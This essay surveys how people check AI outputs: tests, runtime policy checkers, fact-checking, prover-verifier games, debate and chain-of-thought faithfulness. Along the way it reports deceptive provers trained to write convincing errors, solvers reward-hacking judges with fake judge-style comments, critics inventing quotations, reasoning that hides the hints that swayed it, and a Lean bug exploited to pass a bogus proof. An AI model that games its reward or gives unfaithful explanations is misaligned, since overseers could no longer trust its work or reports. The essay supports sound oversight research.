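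Such bugs would matter more if models exploited them unprompted instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen a model do this.

### Program tests

A test runs a program on an input for which someone knows the right output. It provides direct evidence about that input and only indirect evidence about the others. Suppose a shop asks a model for a program that calculates prices, and the model writes

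price × (1 − discount + tax)

Suppose a program calculates the amount to charge as price × (1 − discount + tax), when the correct formula is price × (1 − discount) × (1 + tax). The two results differ by price × discount × tax, so they agree whenever one of the three is zero. A programmer tests an $80 coat with a 25 per cent discount and no tax ($60), the same coat with 10 per cent tax and no discount ($88), and a free item ($0). All three results are right, and changing one thing at a time looks like careful testing. But with both the discount and the tax, the program charges $68 for the coat instead of $66.

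Random inputs would expose this error almost immediately, but they are less useful against rare errors. If a program fails on a share r of inputs, it passes n random tests with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs passes 100 random tests 37 per cent of the time, and 300 tests 5 per cent of the time.

Some faults are so rare that random testing has almost no chance of finding them. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes one in a function that Lean uses to extract part of a text. The fault appears when a program asks for a piece at an astronomically large position, which hardly any tester would try. Ilunga's team found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, then exploited it to make Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was not in Lean's kernel.

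Passing a test is weaker evidence that a program is correct if the search used that test to choose the program, so a developer then needs tests that the search didn't use. A formal proof can cover every input, but only if someone first writes down exactly what the program should do.

### Checking a model while it writes

The *interwhen* framework, which researchers at Microsoft and several universities published in February 2026, checks a model's work while it is in progress. Checking only the finished answer would be too late if a customer-service model had already refunded the wrong account.

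Before the system goes into use, a language model turns each rule in a written policy into a small program. For the rule that refunds must go back to the original payment source, the program compares the source of the payment with the destination of the refund. While the main model works, the system regularly extracts the values these programs need, usually by asking a copy of a model to read the text so far. The main model keeps writing during the check, so checking adds almost no delay when there is no violation. If a program finds a violation, the system discards whatever the main model wrote after the text that was checked and resumes from there with an error message. Actions that change records have to wait for the check. After five unsuccessful corrections, the system returns no solution.

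The researchers tested this on 114 simulated customer-service tasks for a telephone company, using an open model with 30 billion parameters.

| Rules checked | Tasks completed | Tokens, relative to no checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 100% |
| Written policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| Written policy and rules learned from earlier failures | 71.1% | 97% |
| The above and a list of actions that the request requires | 87.7% | 97% |

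Token use fell below the baseline in the last two rows, probably because the error messages steered the model away from unproductive reasoning. Most of the improvement came from rules that were missing from the written policy. For instance, the policy allowed a data refill of at most 2 gigabytes, while the tasks required exactly 2. The gain was much smaller, from 55.0 to 57.7 per cent, with a stronger model (GPT-5.4) and harder tasks.

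Checking intermediate steps also worked better than checking only the answer. On maze problems, it raised accuracy from 88.8 to 97.9 per cent with the same checking programs and up to four attempts.

The checking programs don't evaluate the model's prose, so a persuasive explanation can't make them approve a forbidden refund. Any answer the system returns satisfies every rule for which it has a program, unless it misread a value. Such misreadings occurred in 0.04 per cent of maze states and in none of 14,600 actions in the customer-service and similar tests. In one version, the language model also writes the rules in Lean and proves that each program matches them, so a person has to review only the formal rules. This version completed 83.8 per cent of the telephone tasks. The system still can't enforce an unwritten rule, and a vague rule such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" is hard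 to turn into a program.

### Facts and sources

Most of what people read contains no theorem or program. An automatic fact-checker splits a text into separate claims, retrieves evidence about each one, and judges whether the evidence supports it. Given the sentence "The council cut bus fares in 2023, and road deaths fell by a tenth the next year," it might confirm both the fare cut and the fall in deaths. But many readers will also conclude that cheaper buses saved lives. The sentence never states this, so the fact-checker would not extract it as a claim to check.

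*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) adds two steps to this process: choosing which claims are worth the effort of checking, and investigating who published the evidence. Schlichtkrull points out that a text's wording is a poor guide to its truth, since models can imitate a trustworthy style. Existing fact-checks are very useful because misleading claims tend to recur, but there are none for a newly invented claim.

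Automatic accuracy ratings can come close to human ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion, GPT-4o with web search largely agreed with professional fact-checkers on which messages were more accurate. That agreement doesn't measure how many false claims the model accepted.

Even a low error rate causes trouble in a long text. Suppose a fact-checker misses 10 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones. If a deceiver hides one false claim among 20 true ones, the checker catches it nine times in ten but also raises one false alarm on average. The reader then has to work out which flagged claim is false.

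A correct fact-check also has to change what the reader does, and the reader may be another model. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 fictional cases in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked them whether to include the document in a summary for the user. He reported that, on average, the models included 88 per cent of the documents when given neither a fact-check nor a warning about the source, 39 per cent with a fact-check, 15 per cent with a warning, and 5 per cent with both. Because the cases were invented, the models didn't have to find the evidence, which is often the harder part. The figures also don't show how many honest documents the models would have rejected after a mistaken warning.

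Retrieval can go wrong even when every source is accurate. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that search agents, models that look things up before answering, sometimes apply true evidence to the wrong question. For example, the presenters at one Academy Awards ceremony first announced the wrong film as Best Picture. An agent asked for the official winner found an accurate text about that film and named it as the winner.

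The team rewrote benchmark questions so that each closely resembled another question with a different answer, then added accurate documents about that other question to the search results. They tested three models on four sets of 100 questions. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 points in the worst case. Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5 mini lost between 8 and 9 points on average, while Gemini 3 Flash lost less than half a point. Gemini's average loss was small because it gained 9 points on one set, where it used the extra documents as clues.

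When GPT-5 mini was told to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported, it gave the neighbouring answer 14.3 per cent of the time, down from 20.7 per cent. Its accuracy barely improved, from 52.0 to 53.7 per cent, and remained below the roughly 64 per cent it reached without the added documents. A filter for misinformation wouldn't remove these documents, because nothing in them is false. A company could exploit this weakness by publishing accurate pages about a product that almost meets a buyer's requirements.

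### Invented court decisions

An invented court decision should be one of the easiest falsehoods to catch, because searching a legal database shows whether it exists. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. By November 2025, a public database kept by legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases around the world in which AI-fabricated material had reached a court.

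These are only the cases that somebody noticed, so the true number is higher. They show that an easy check doesn't help if the person filing the document doesn't run it. Courts could automatically search for every citation when a document arrives. This would catch decisions that don't exist, but not a real decision cited for something it never held. Catching that requires comparing the decision with the exact claim, which is the step where the search agents failed.

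### Automatic reviewers

Language models can also review a whole argument, including parts that no database covers. But the models that reviewed fabricated papers often noticed a problem and recommended acceptance anyway. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (August 2025), Dycke and Gurevych tested whether faulty reasoning affects such reviews.

The researchers took 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and had a model create 391 flawed versions by damaging the link between evidence and conclusions. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause or removed a condition from a finding. Others added an unsupported result to a conclusion, or weakened a result without changing the conclusion. For comparison, the researchers made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. Human annotators examined a sample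 of the flawed versions and judged that about 90 per cent of the edits made the paper unsound.

Dycke and Gurevych then had twelve automatic reviewers assess the papers, and measured changes in each review's score, share of positive comments and number of points about soundness. No reviewer's output changed significantly more for the flawed versions than for the harmless ones. To confirm that their method could detect a difference, they created an artificial reviewer that added one comment about the flaw and lowered its score. They measured each reviewer's response to the flaws as a multiple of the ordinary variation between reviews of harmless versions. The response was 1.70 for the artificial reviewer and 0.13 for the best real one.

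Even when only the style or layout of a paper changed, the old and new reviews shared only 27 to 57 per cent of their points, depending on the reviewer. A fabricator could therefore improve his chances by making such edits until he got a favourable review.

The reviewers included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are far behind current models, so their failure is weak evidence about what the best models would notice today. The team also didn't test whether human reviewers who were unaware of the edits would catch them. People might have missed many too, since some edits were as small as changing 0.907 to 0.807 in a table.

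### Claims that no automatic check settles

A forecast can't be compared with the outcome until the date arrives. Before then, a program can check the data and arithmetic behind it, but not whether the future will resemble the past. If the forecast is a probability, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether it was accurate. If a system gives a 70 per cent chance to events that happen 60 per cent of the time, it takes roughly a hundred such forecasts to distinguish the error from chance. A good record on one kind of event is also weak evidence that the system can forecast a new kind.

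A causal claim can be wrong even when every number in it is right. A text might correctly report that road deaths fell by a tenth after a town cut its bus fares. If deaths also fell by a tenth in neighbouring towns that kept their fares the same, the fare cut probably had little to do with it. To discover this, a checker has to look for a comparison that the text never mentions. If no good comparison exists, only a new study could answer the question.

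Selective evidence is difficult to catch for a similar reason. Suppose 20 sound studies have tested a treatment, and five found a benefit. An article that accurately describes only those five will pass a check of each claim, even though the other fifteen contradict its message. Costello and colleagues saw something close to this when GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments, still raised belief in conspiracy theories. An automatic search might find the fifteen missing studies, but checking the article would then require judging which of them tested the same treatment on similar patients, and specialists often disagree about that.

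## Can answers be written so that people can check them?

When no automatic check can settle a claim, a person has to judge it. Mistakes are harder to spot in an answer that is hard to follow, such as the tangled program that a student accepted in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can tell from reading an answer whether it is correct. Researchers have tried training models to write more legible answers, and have also tried giving the reader a second model that argues against the first.

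### Training a writer against a weaker checker

The best-known training method comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judges them. The verifier stands in for a human reader who may be unable to solve the problem alone. The prover earns rewards for correct and convincing solutions in its helpful role, and for wrong and convincing ones in its deceptive role.

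The game aims at two properties. Completeness means that the helpful role solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Let c(x, z) be 1 if z is a correct solution to problem x and 0 if it is wrong, and let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. For the helpful prover π, any prover π′ of the same kind and every problem x:

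completeness: c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1

soundness: if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, even from someone searching for one it will accept. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an ideal version of the game, the verifier has both properties at equilibrium. Their proof allows the verifier to be a perfect judge, so it doesn't show that a small model can have these properties. In practice, they aimed for a verifier that is usually right and hard to fool.

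Each round of training has two stages. The team first trains the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to score the right ones higher. The team then holds the verifier fixed and trains the prover. For each problem, a program randomly assigns the prover a helpful or deceptive role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the verifier scores them. The round ends when the deceptive role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's right ones. Both models start afresh in the next round, except that solutions from both roles are added to the verifier's training examples.

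If V is the verifier's score for a solution, the prover's reward is

k × r × (V − average V of the batch), if V is above average

−1, otherwise

The program checks each answer against an answer key and sets k to 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The value of r is 1 for the helpful role and −1 for the deceptive role. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the coat problem, and their scores, invented for this example, average 0.8.

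| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the deceptive role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, $66 | 2.0 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Tidy shortcut, $68 | 1.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Muddled, $66 | 0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Careless, $60.50 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the model loses more reward for a muddled correct answer than for a tidy wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles soon developed different styles under this reward, so the verifier could learn to recognise the styles instead of the errors.

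### Clearer solutions and subtler errors

For comparison, the team trained a prover only to reach correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and, late in training, became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. People who had 45 seconds per solution took longer to judge these solutions, and judged them less accurately, than when they judged the original model's.

In the game, the helpful role's solutions stayed coherent. Across about 16,000 judgments, people judged them faster and more accurately from one round to the next. By the end, the trained model solved many more problems than the original model, and people judged its solutions about as well as they judged the original's, so the game preserved legibility but didn't improve it.

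The deceptive role's errors became subtler in later rounds. Early on, the verifier gave a high score to a rambling essay about why a man might sell lemonade. A later solution correctly added up the areas of three rooms, but then gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the answer from three gallons of paint to four, and the remaining steps were sound. People caught fewer of the deceptive role's errors in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue is more likely than practice to have distorted the result, because practice should have made people better at the later rounds.

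The method therefore also trains a model to write convincing errors. The same model plays both roles, and a passage in its instructions determines which one, so anyone who obtained the model could probably use the deceptive role unless the developer had removed it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the deceptive solutions to train models that find flaws, much as Juneja and colleagues trained their scorer on deliberately wrong steps, but someone could also use those solutions unchanged to deceive people.

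The verifier, on the other hand, became better at scoring candidates for search. Given equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, it picked a right one as the best more often in later rounds. New attackers also needed more training to fool it. This worked only for some sizes of verifier. A verifier trained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation led to repetitive nonsense, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

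### The accuracy cost of legibility

The helpful model solved fewer problems than the model trained on correct answers alone, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at about 60 and 80 per cent respectively. At those rates, the helpful model gives twice as many wrong answers, so readers accept fewer wrong answers from it only if they are less than half as likely to accept each one as they are with the other model.

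Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs by first training a solver only to be right, then training a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier without changing the answer. A deceptive translator was given the correct answer and argued for a wrong one. Completeness now requires the verifier to accept every correct solution, but no longer requires the solver to be right every time.

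On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9 per cent. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game got 22.3 per cent. On a test set, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Kim and Lee call this measure faithfulness, but it checks only whether the final answers match.

The separation removed the loss of accuracy, but nobody has shown that it keeps the benefit for readers. Kim and Lee report only that the explanations became shorter and more structured, and did not test them on people. The solver was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is long out of date. The comparison may also overstate the loss of accuracy, because the prover in their ordinary game could not reason before writing its explanation.

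The translator must also explain the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43 per cent of the test. Even for these, it earns a higher reward when the verifier finds its explanation more convincing than average. An explanation loses 2 points if its score is below average and always fewer if its score is above average, because no score in a batch of four can be 2 standard deviations above the mean. The translator therefore learns to present errors convincingly, and readers depend on the verifier to catch them.

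### Two models and a judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them, whereas a single model wrote both sides of the explanations that Palod and colleagues tested. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the story, but the judge did not. They argued for three rounds, and a program marked quotations that really appeared in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

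Both the debaters and the single adviser used best-of-16 to find the arguments most likely to persuade the judge. The scorer had no access to the story and no information about which answer was right.

| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also compared weaker and stronger persuaders, using models as judges. Judges chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as single advisers did. The models were already good at arguing for right answers, so selection for persuasiveness had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

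The decline with a single adviser may be partly due to a bad judge. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the model judge sided with the adviser about 90 per cent of the time. But the debate result held up with a better-calibrated judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

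### Why an opponent can help

Khan and colleagues rated the persuasiveness of each side with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If T is the rating of the case for the right answer and F the rating of the case for the wrong one, the judge chooses correctly with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((F − T)/400))

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the two sides' ratings. If the right side leads by 100 points, the judge is correct 64 per cent of the time, and adding 150 points to both sides doesn't change that. If search adds 200 points to the right side and 100 to the wrong one, the lead grows to 200 and the judge is correct 76 per cent of the time. If only the wrong side searches and gains 150 points, it leads by 50 and the judge's accuracy falls to 43 per cent.

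In the experiment, the side with the right answer gained more from a larger sample of arguments, probably because the story contained passages that supported that answer, and a larger sample was more likely to include an argument that quoted them. When human judges of debates were wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations.

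With a single adviser, this usually happened because the judge failed to draw out quotations that counted against the adviser's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier experiment with human advisers, who obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent has a reason to bring up what the adviser leaves out, so debate could expose the selective use of evidence, which checking each claim separately misses.

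Checking an answer depends on evidence the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

### When the opponent knows no more than the judge

Later experiments have tested debate without a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

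Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people's judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 making the arguments. People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, while those who had a single adviser fell from 51.3 to 48.8. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the group started below chance. Guessing again at random would have raised its score to about 50 per cent, so the debates may explain only part of the gain. The difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgments of people who had read debates, the majority vote of small groups improved from 43 to 62.5 per cent correct.

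Model judges had mixed results after reading debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this fall could be due to chance. Three other commercial models showed no clear change.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. One model answered programming or logic problems, a critic of equal strength said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the answer. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with the critic than when it saw only the first model's defense of its answer, and its false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

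In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked the answers much less often when a critic was present, and took its opinion as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic that can't find the error can't help the judge find it. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so this protection need not take much computation.

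### When the judge rewards the wrong things

A model can also learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers produced an accuracy of 77.3 per cent.

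The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Even with a limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to quibble with them, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. When the team weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

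Kenton and colleagues also tested a setup with no critic, in which the solver wrote short numbered steps to make its solutions easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster, so a tidy layout alone does not make an answer checkable.

Two other experiments from 2026 had less encouraging results. In one, Gould and colleagues used best-of-N sampling instead of training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but searching for more persuasive critiques added little. In the other, Wells and colleagues found that training made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

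People are also vulnerable to manipulative rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Manipulative rhetoric moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. However, the team reused the opponent's original speeches, so the opponent had no chance to respond to that rhetoric.

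All these experiments supplied an opponent. The people running an influence campaign have no reason to supply one, and their readers usually see the message without a rebuttal. Readers could ask another model for a critique, but only if they already have some reason to doubt the message. Cheaper search would make a good critique cheaper too.

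## Do faithfulness measures reveal misleading explanations?

A critic, like a reader, judges the argument a model has written, but the model may have reached its answer some other way. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is separate from correctness, as four possible replies to the coat problem show.

| | Right answer ($66) | Wrong answer ($68) |
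|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model takes 25 per cent off, adds tax to the remaining 60, and writes exactly that. | The model adds the two percentages together, takes 15 per cent off, and writes exactly that. |
| Unfaithful | The prompt happens to include an answer key. The model copies $66 from it, then writes a calculation that doesn't mention the key. | The customer guesses $68. The model adopts the guess, then writes the 15-per-cent shortcut to justify it. |

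The two wrong replies could be identical word for word, so reading them would not show which was faithful.

Faithful and unfaithful explanations are both common, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than a thousand explanations by four models. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so the experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or an argument built backwards from its conclusion. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that the released data contain 682 faithful and 107 unfaithful explanations of right answers, and 281 faithful and 233 unfaithful explanations of wrong ones. Shen and colleagues give somewhat different totals in their own paper.

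Even a perfect faithfulness measure would miss some wrong answers. Of the 1,303 answers, 39 per cent were wrong. If a detector removed every answer with an unfaithful explanation, 29 per cent of the remaining answers would still be wrong, and 107 right answers would be lost. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer at least shows the real mistake, so a careful reader has a chance of finding it.

### Planting a hint

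In the most common test, an experimenter adds something to the prompt that could sway a model's answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 2023 that did this by suggesting an answer in the prompt, or by making (A) the right option in every example. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations usually left out the cause.

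Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version on 12 open reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. The hints included a citation of a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation, and a claim that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young counted a response as influenced if the model switched to the hinted option, then used a judge model to classify whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint.

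faithfulness rate = influenced responses that acknowledge the hint / all influenced responses

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 responses it influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, the professor 54 per cent and the earlier conversation 36 per cent.

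The rate also depends heavily on how responses are judged. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6 per cent for the same responses. For the professor hint it gave 97 per cent instead of 54, probably because reasoning that merely mentions a professor passes a keyword search. Rates differ as much between experiments: DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent of hints in an earlier Anthropic experiment and 75 per cent in Young's, which used more explicit hints. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one experiment than for measuring how honest reasoning models are.

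A model may also change its answer by chance. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model got wrong without a hint and right with one, though its reasoning never mentioned the hint. When they asked them again without the hint, the model solved 59 per cent. Some of the hint's apparent hidden influence may therefore have been ordinary variation between samples. Young reduced this risk by setting the temperature to zero. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help, then adds hints towards a wrong answer that the model would be unlikely to reach by chance.

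Readers who see only the final answer learn much less about whether a hint influenced it. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers are usually short summaries that omit most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who reads only the answer won't learn that his guess determined it.

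### Altering the reasoning

Other tests edit the reasoning and watch the answer. If the answer depends on the written steps, removing one should make the model less likely to give it. A common score averages this effect over all T steps:

score = (1/T) × Σ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except step i)|

Suppose a model answers $66 with probability 0.9 after reading all three of its reasoning steps, and with probability 0.8, 0.3 or 0.7 depending on which step is removed. The probability changes by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, so the score, which is the average change, is 0.3. Researchers have taken a high score as a sign of faithfulness.

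On the expert-labelled data, faithful explanations scored lower than unfaithful ones, the reverse of what the score should show. Among right answers, faithful explanations averaged 0.23 and unfaithful ones 0.41. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can really solve a problem can redo a missing step, so removing the step doesn't change its answer, while a model justifying an answer it could not have worked out depends more on the exact text. If so, the score measures how much the answer depends on the explanation's wording, not how the model first reached it.

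Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, insert a faulty argument instead. For the coat problem, the program would begin the model's reasoning with the 15-per-cent shortcut and let the model continue. Another model then identifies which answer each part of the output supports. To count as faithful, the output must meet two conditions:

1. The reasoning, explanation and answer agree with each other, both with and without the inserted argument, or the model explains why it changed its position.
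2. The inserted argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

A model that keeps defending $68 and then answers $66 without acknowledging the change fails the first condition. Twelve open reasoning models failed on 49.7 per cent of outputs, mostly because of such inconsistencies, and did worst in mathematics and programming. Comparisons within model families suggested that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can reduce faithfulness even when accuracy does not fall. Han and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and tasks.

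The second condition is questionable because, as written, it appears to fail a model that points out the inserted mistake and returns to its original answer, which is what most users would want. Models can also resist good arguments. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted complete correct solutions into three models' reasoning on competition problems. The models often kept going for thousands of tokens, and sometimes rejected the solution. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that an edit can change a text's meaning in unintended ways, which makes any change in the answer harder to interpret.

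Researchers can test a faithfulness measure by giving a model secret help and checking whether the score changes. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) does this with undisclosed answers and outlines of the reasoning, and reports that its own score could locate where the help had an effect. Such a test shows that a score can detect the kind of unfaithfulness the experimenter created, but the score may miss other kinds.

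### Was the evidence used?

Models that search for documents can be unfaithful in another way, by retrieving a source and then ignoring it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) check whether each search query follows from the model's reasoning, whether the next reasoning step uses the retrieved document, and whether the final answer follows from the last reasoning step. They score each check by the share of cases that pass.

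Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter search agent trained only to answer correctly, usually wrote sensible queries. But on a set of questions that require several documents, a judge found that its reasoning used the retrieved material only 56 per cent of the time. Developers also rewarded another version for correct formatting. The two versions were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning 81 per cent of the time for the first version but just 15 per cent for the second.

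All three measures compare one piece of text with another, so a model that summarizes a document accurately but answers from memory would pass. To find out whether the document affected the answer, a tester would also have to remove or change the document and see whether the answer changed. Fact-checking the document is a separate task, since a model can faithfully use a false source.

### The weak spot is wrong answers

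A person worried about a convincing error needs to judge one particular explanation, and average rates for a model don't help much with that. Angdembay and colleagues tested several methods for judging individual explanations. They gave each method pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and measured how often it rated the unfaithful one as more suspicious. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

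| Method | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing only whether the answer is wrong | 70% | – | – |
| Removing steps, scored as intended | 35% | 33% | 47% |
| Asking a judge model | 78% | 83% | 68% |

On wrong answers, none of the formula-based measures did detectably better than chance. The judge model still helped, but less than on right answers. So detection was worst for the explanations that could do the most harm. The overall figures look better partly because unfaithfulness and error tend to occur together.

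The judge was GPT-4o-mini with a single prompt, and the four models that wrote the explanations are also far behind today's. A current judge might do much better, though current models may also write more convincing rationalizations. The experts who labelled the data probably knew which answers were right, which could have influenced their labels. For one of the models, a simple classifier based on its internal activity scored about 67 per cent on wrong answers and picked up information that the judge missed. The classifier requires access to the model's weights, so ordinary users of commercial chatbots can't use it.

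### Rewarding faithful reasoning

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make search agents more faithful by changing the reward in training:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning uses the evidence + 0.02 × reasoning contains the answer

A smaller judge model was trained to imitate a large one, which would have been too expensive to call throughout training. Across seven sets of questions, the average score for using evidence rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and the score for matching the answer to the reasoning rose from 0.81 to 0.87. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 43.1 to 44.5 per cent, so more faithful reasoning need not reduce accuracy.

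The gain in using evidence is less certain than it looks, because the small judge that gave the reward also appears to have graded the result. It agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from before this training, when no model had been trained against it. The team saw signs of this problem when they rewarded the use of evidence from the start. That score rose even further, to 0.77, but accuracy was lower than when they began by rewarding correctness alone, which they describe as the model learning to exploit the reward. A measure of faithfulness can therefore be over-optimized like any other scorer.

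Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, ties answers to reasons without any training. Before choosing each token of the answer, the program computes its probability twice, once from the question and the reasoning together and once from the question alone. It then favours tokens that the reasoning made more likely:

new probability ∝ p(with reasoning) × [p(with reasoning) / p(without reasoning)]^α

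Suppose the model has written the 15-per-cent shortcut, and only two answers are possible. The model gives $68 a probability of 0.6 and $66 a probability of 0.4 with the reasoning, but 0.2 and 0.8 from the question alone. When α is 1, as in the main tests, $68 gets a weight of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and $66 gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The probability of $68, the wrong answer, therefore rises from 60 to 90 per cent. If the reasoning had been sound, the same calculation would have favoured the right answer.

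The answers do become more dependent on the written reasoning. When Yamaguchi gave an 8-billion-parameter model reasoning taken from unrelated grade-school problems, its accuracy fell to 28 per cent with the new method, compared with 43 per cent under ordinary decoding. When the model used its own reasoning, the method raised accuracy from 89.2 to 89.9 per cent on the grade-school problems and from 17.2 to 27.6 per cent on a harder set. An annotator checked the reasoning for all 1,319 grade-school problems. The method fixed 10 of the 33 wrong answers that followed correct reasoning and none of the 110 that followed incorrect reasoning.

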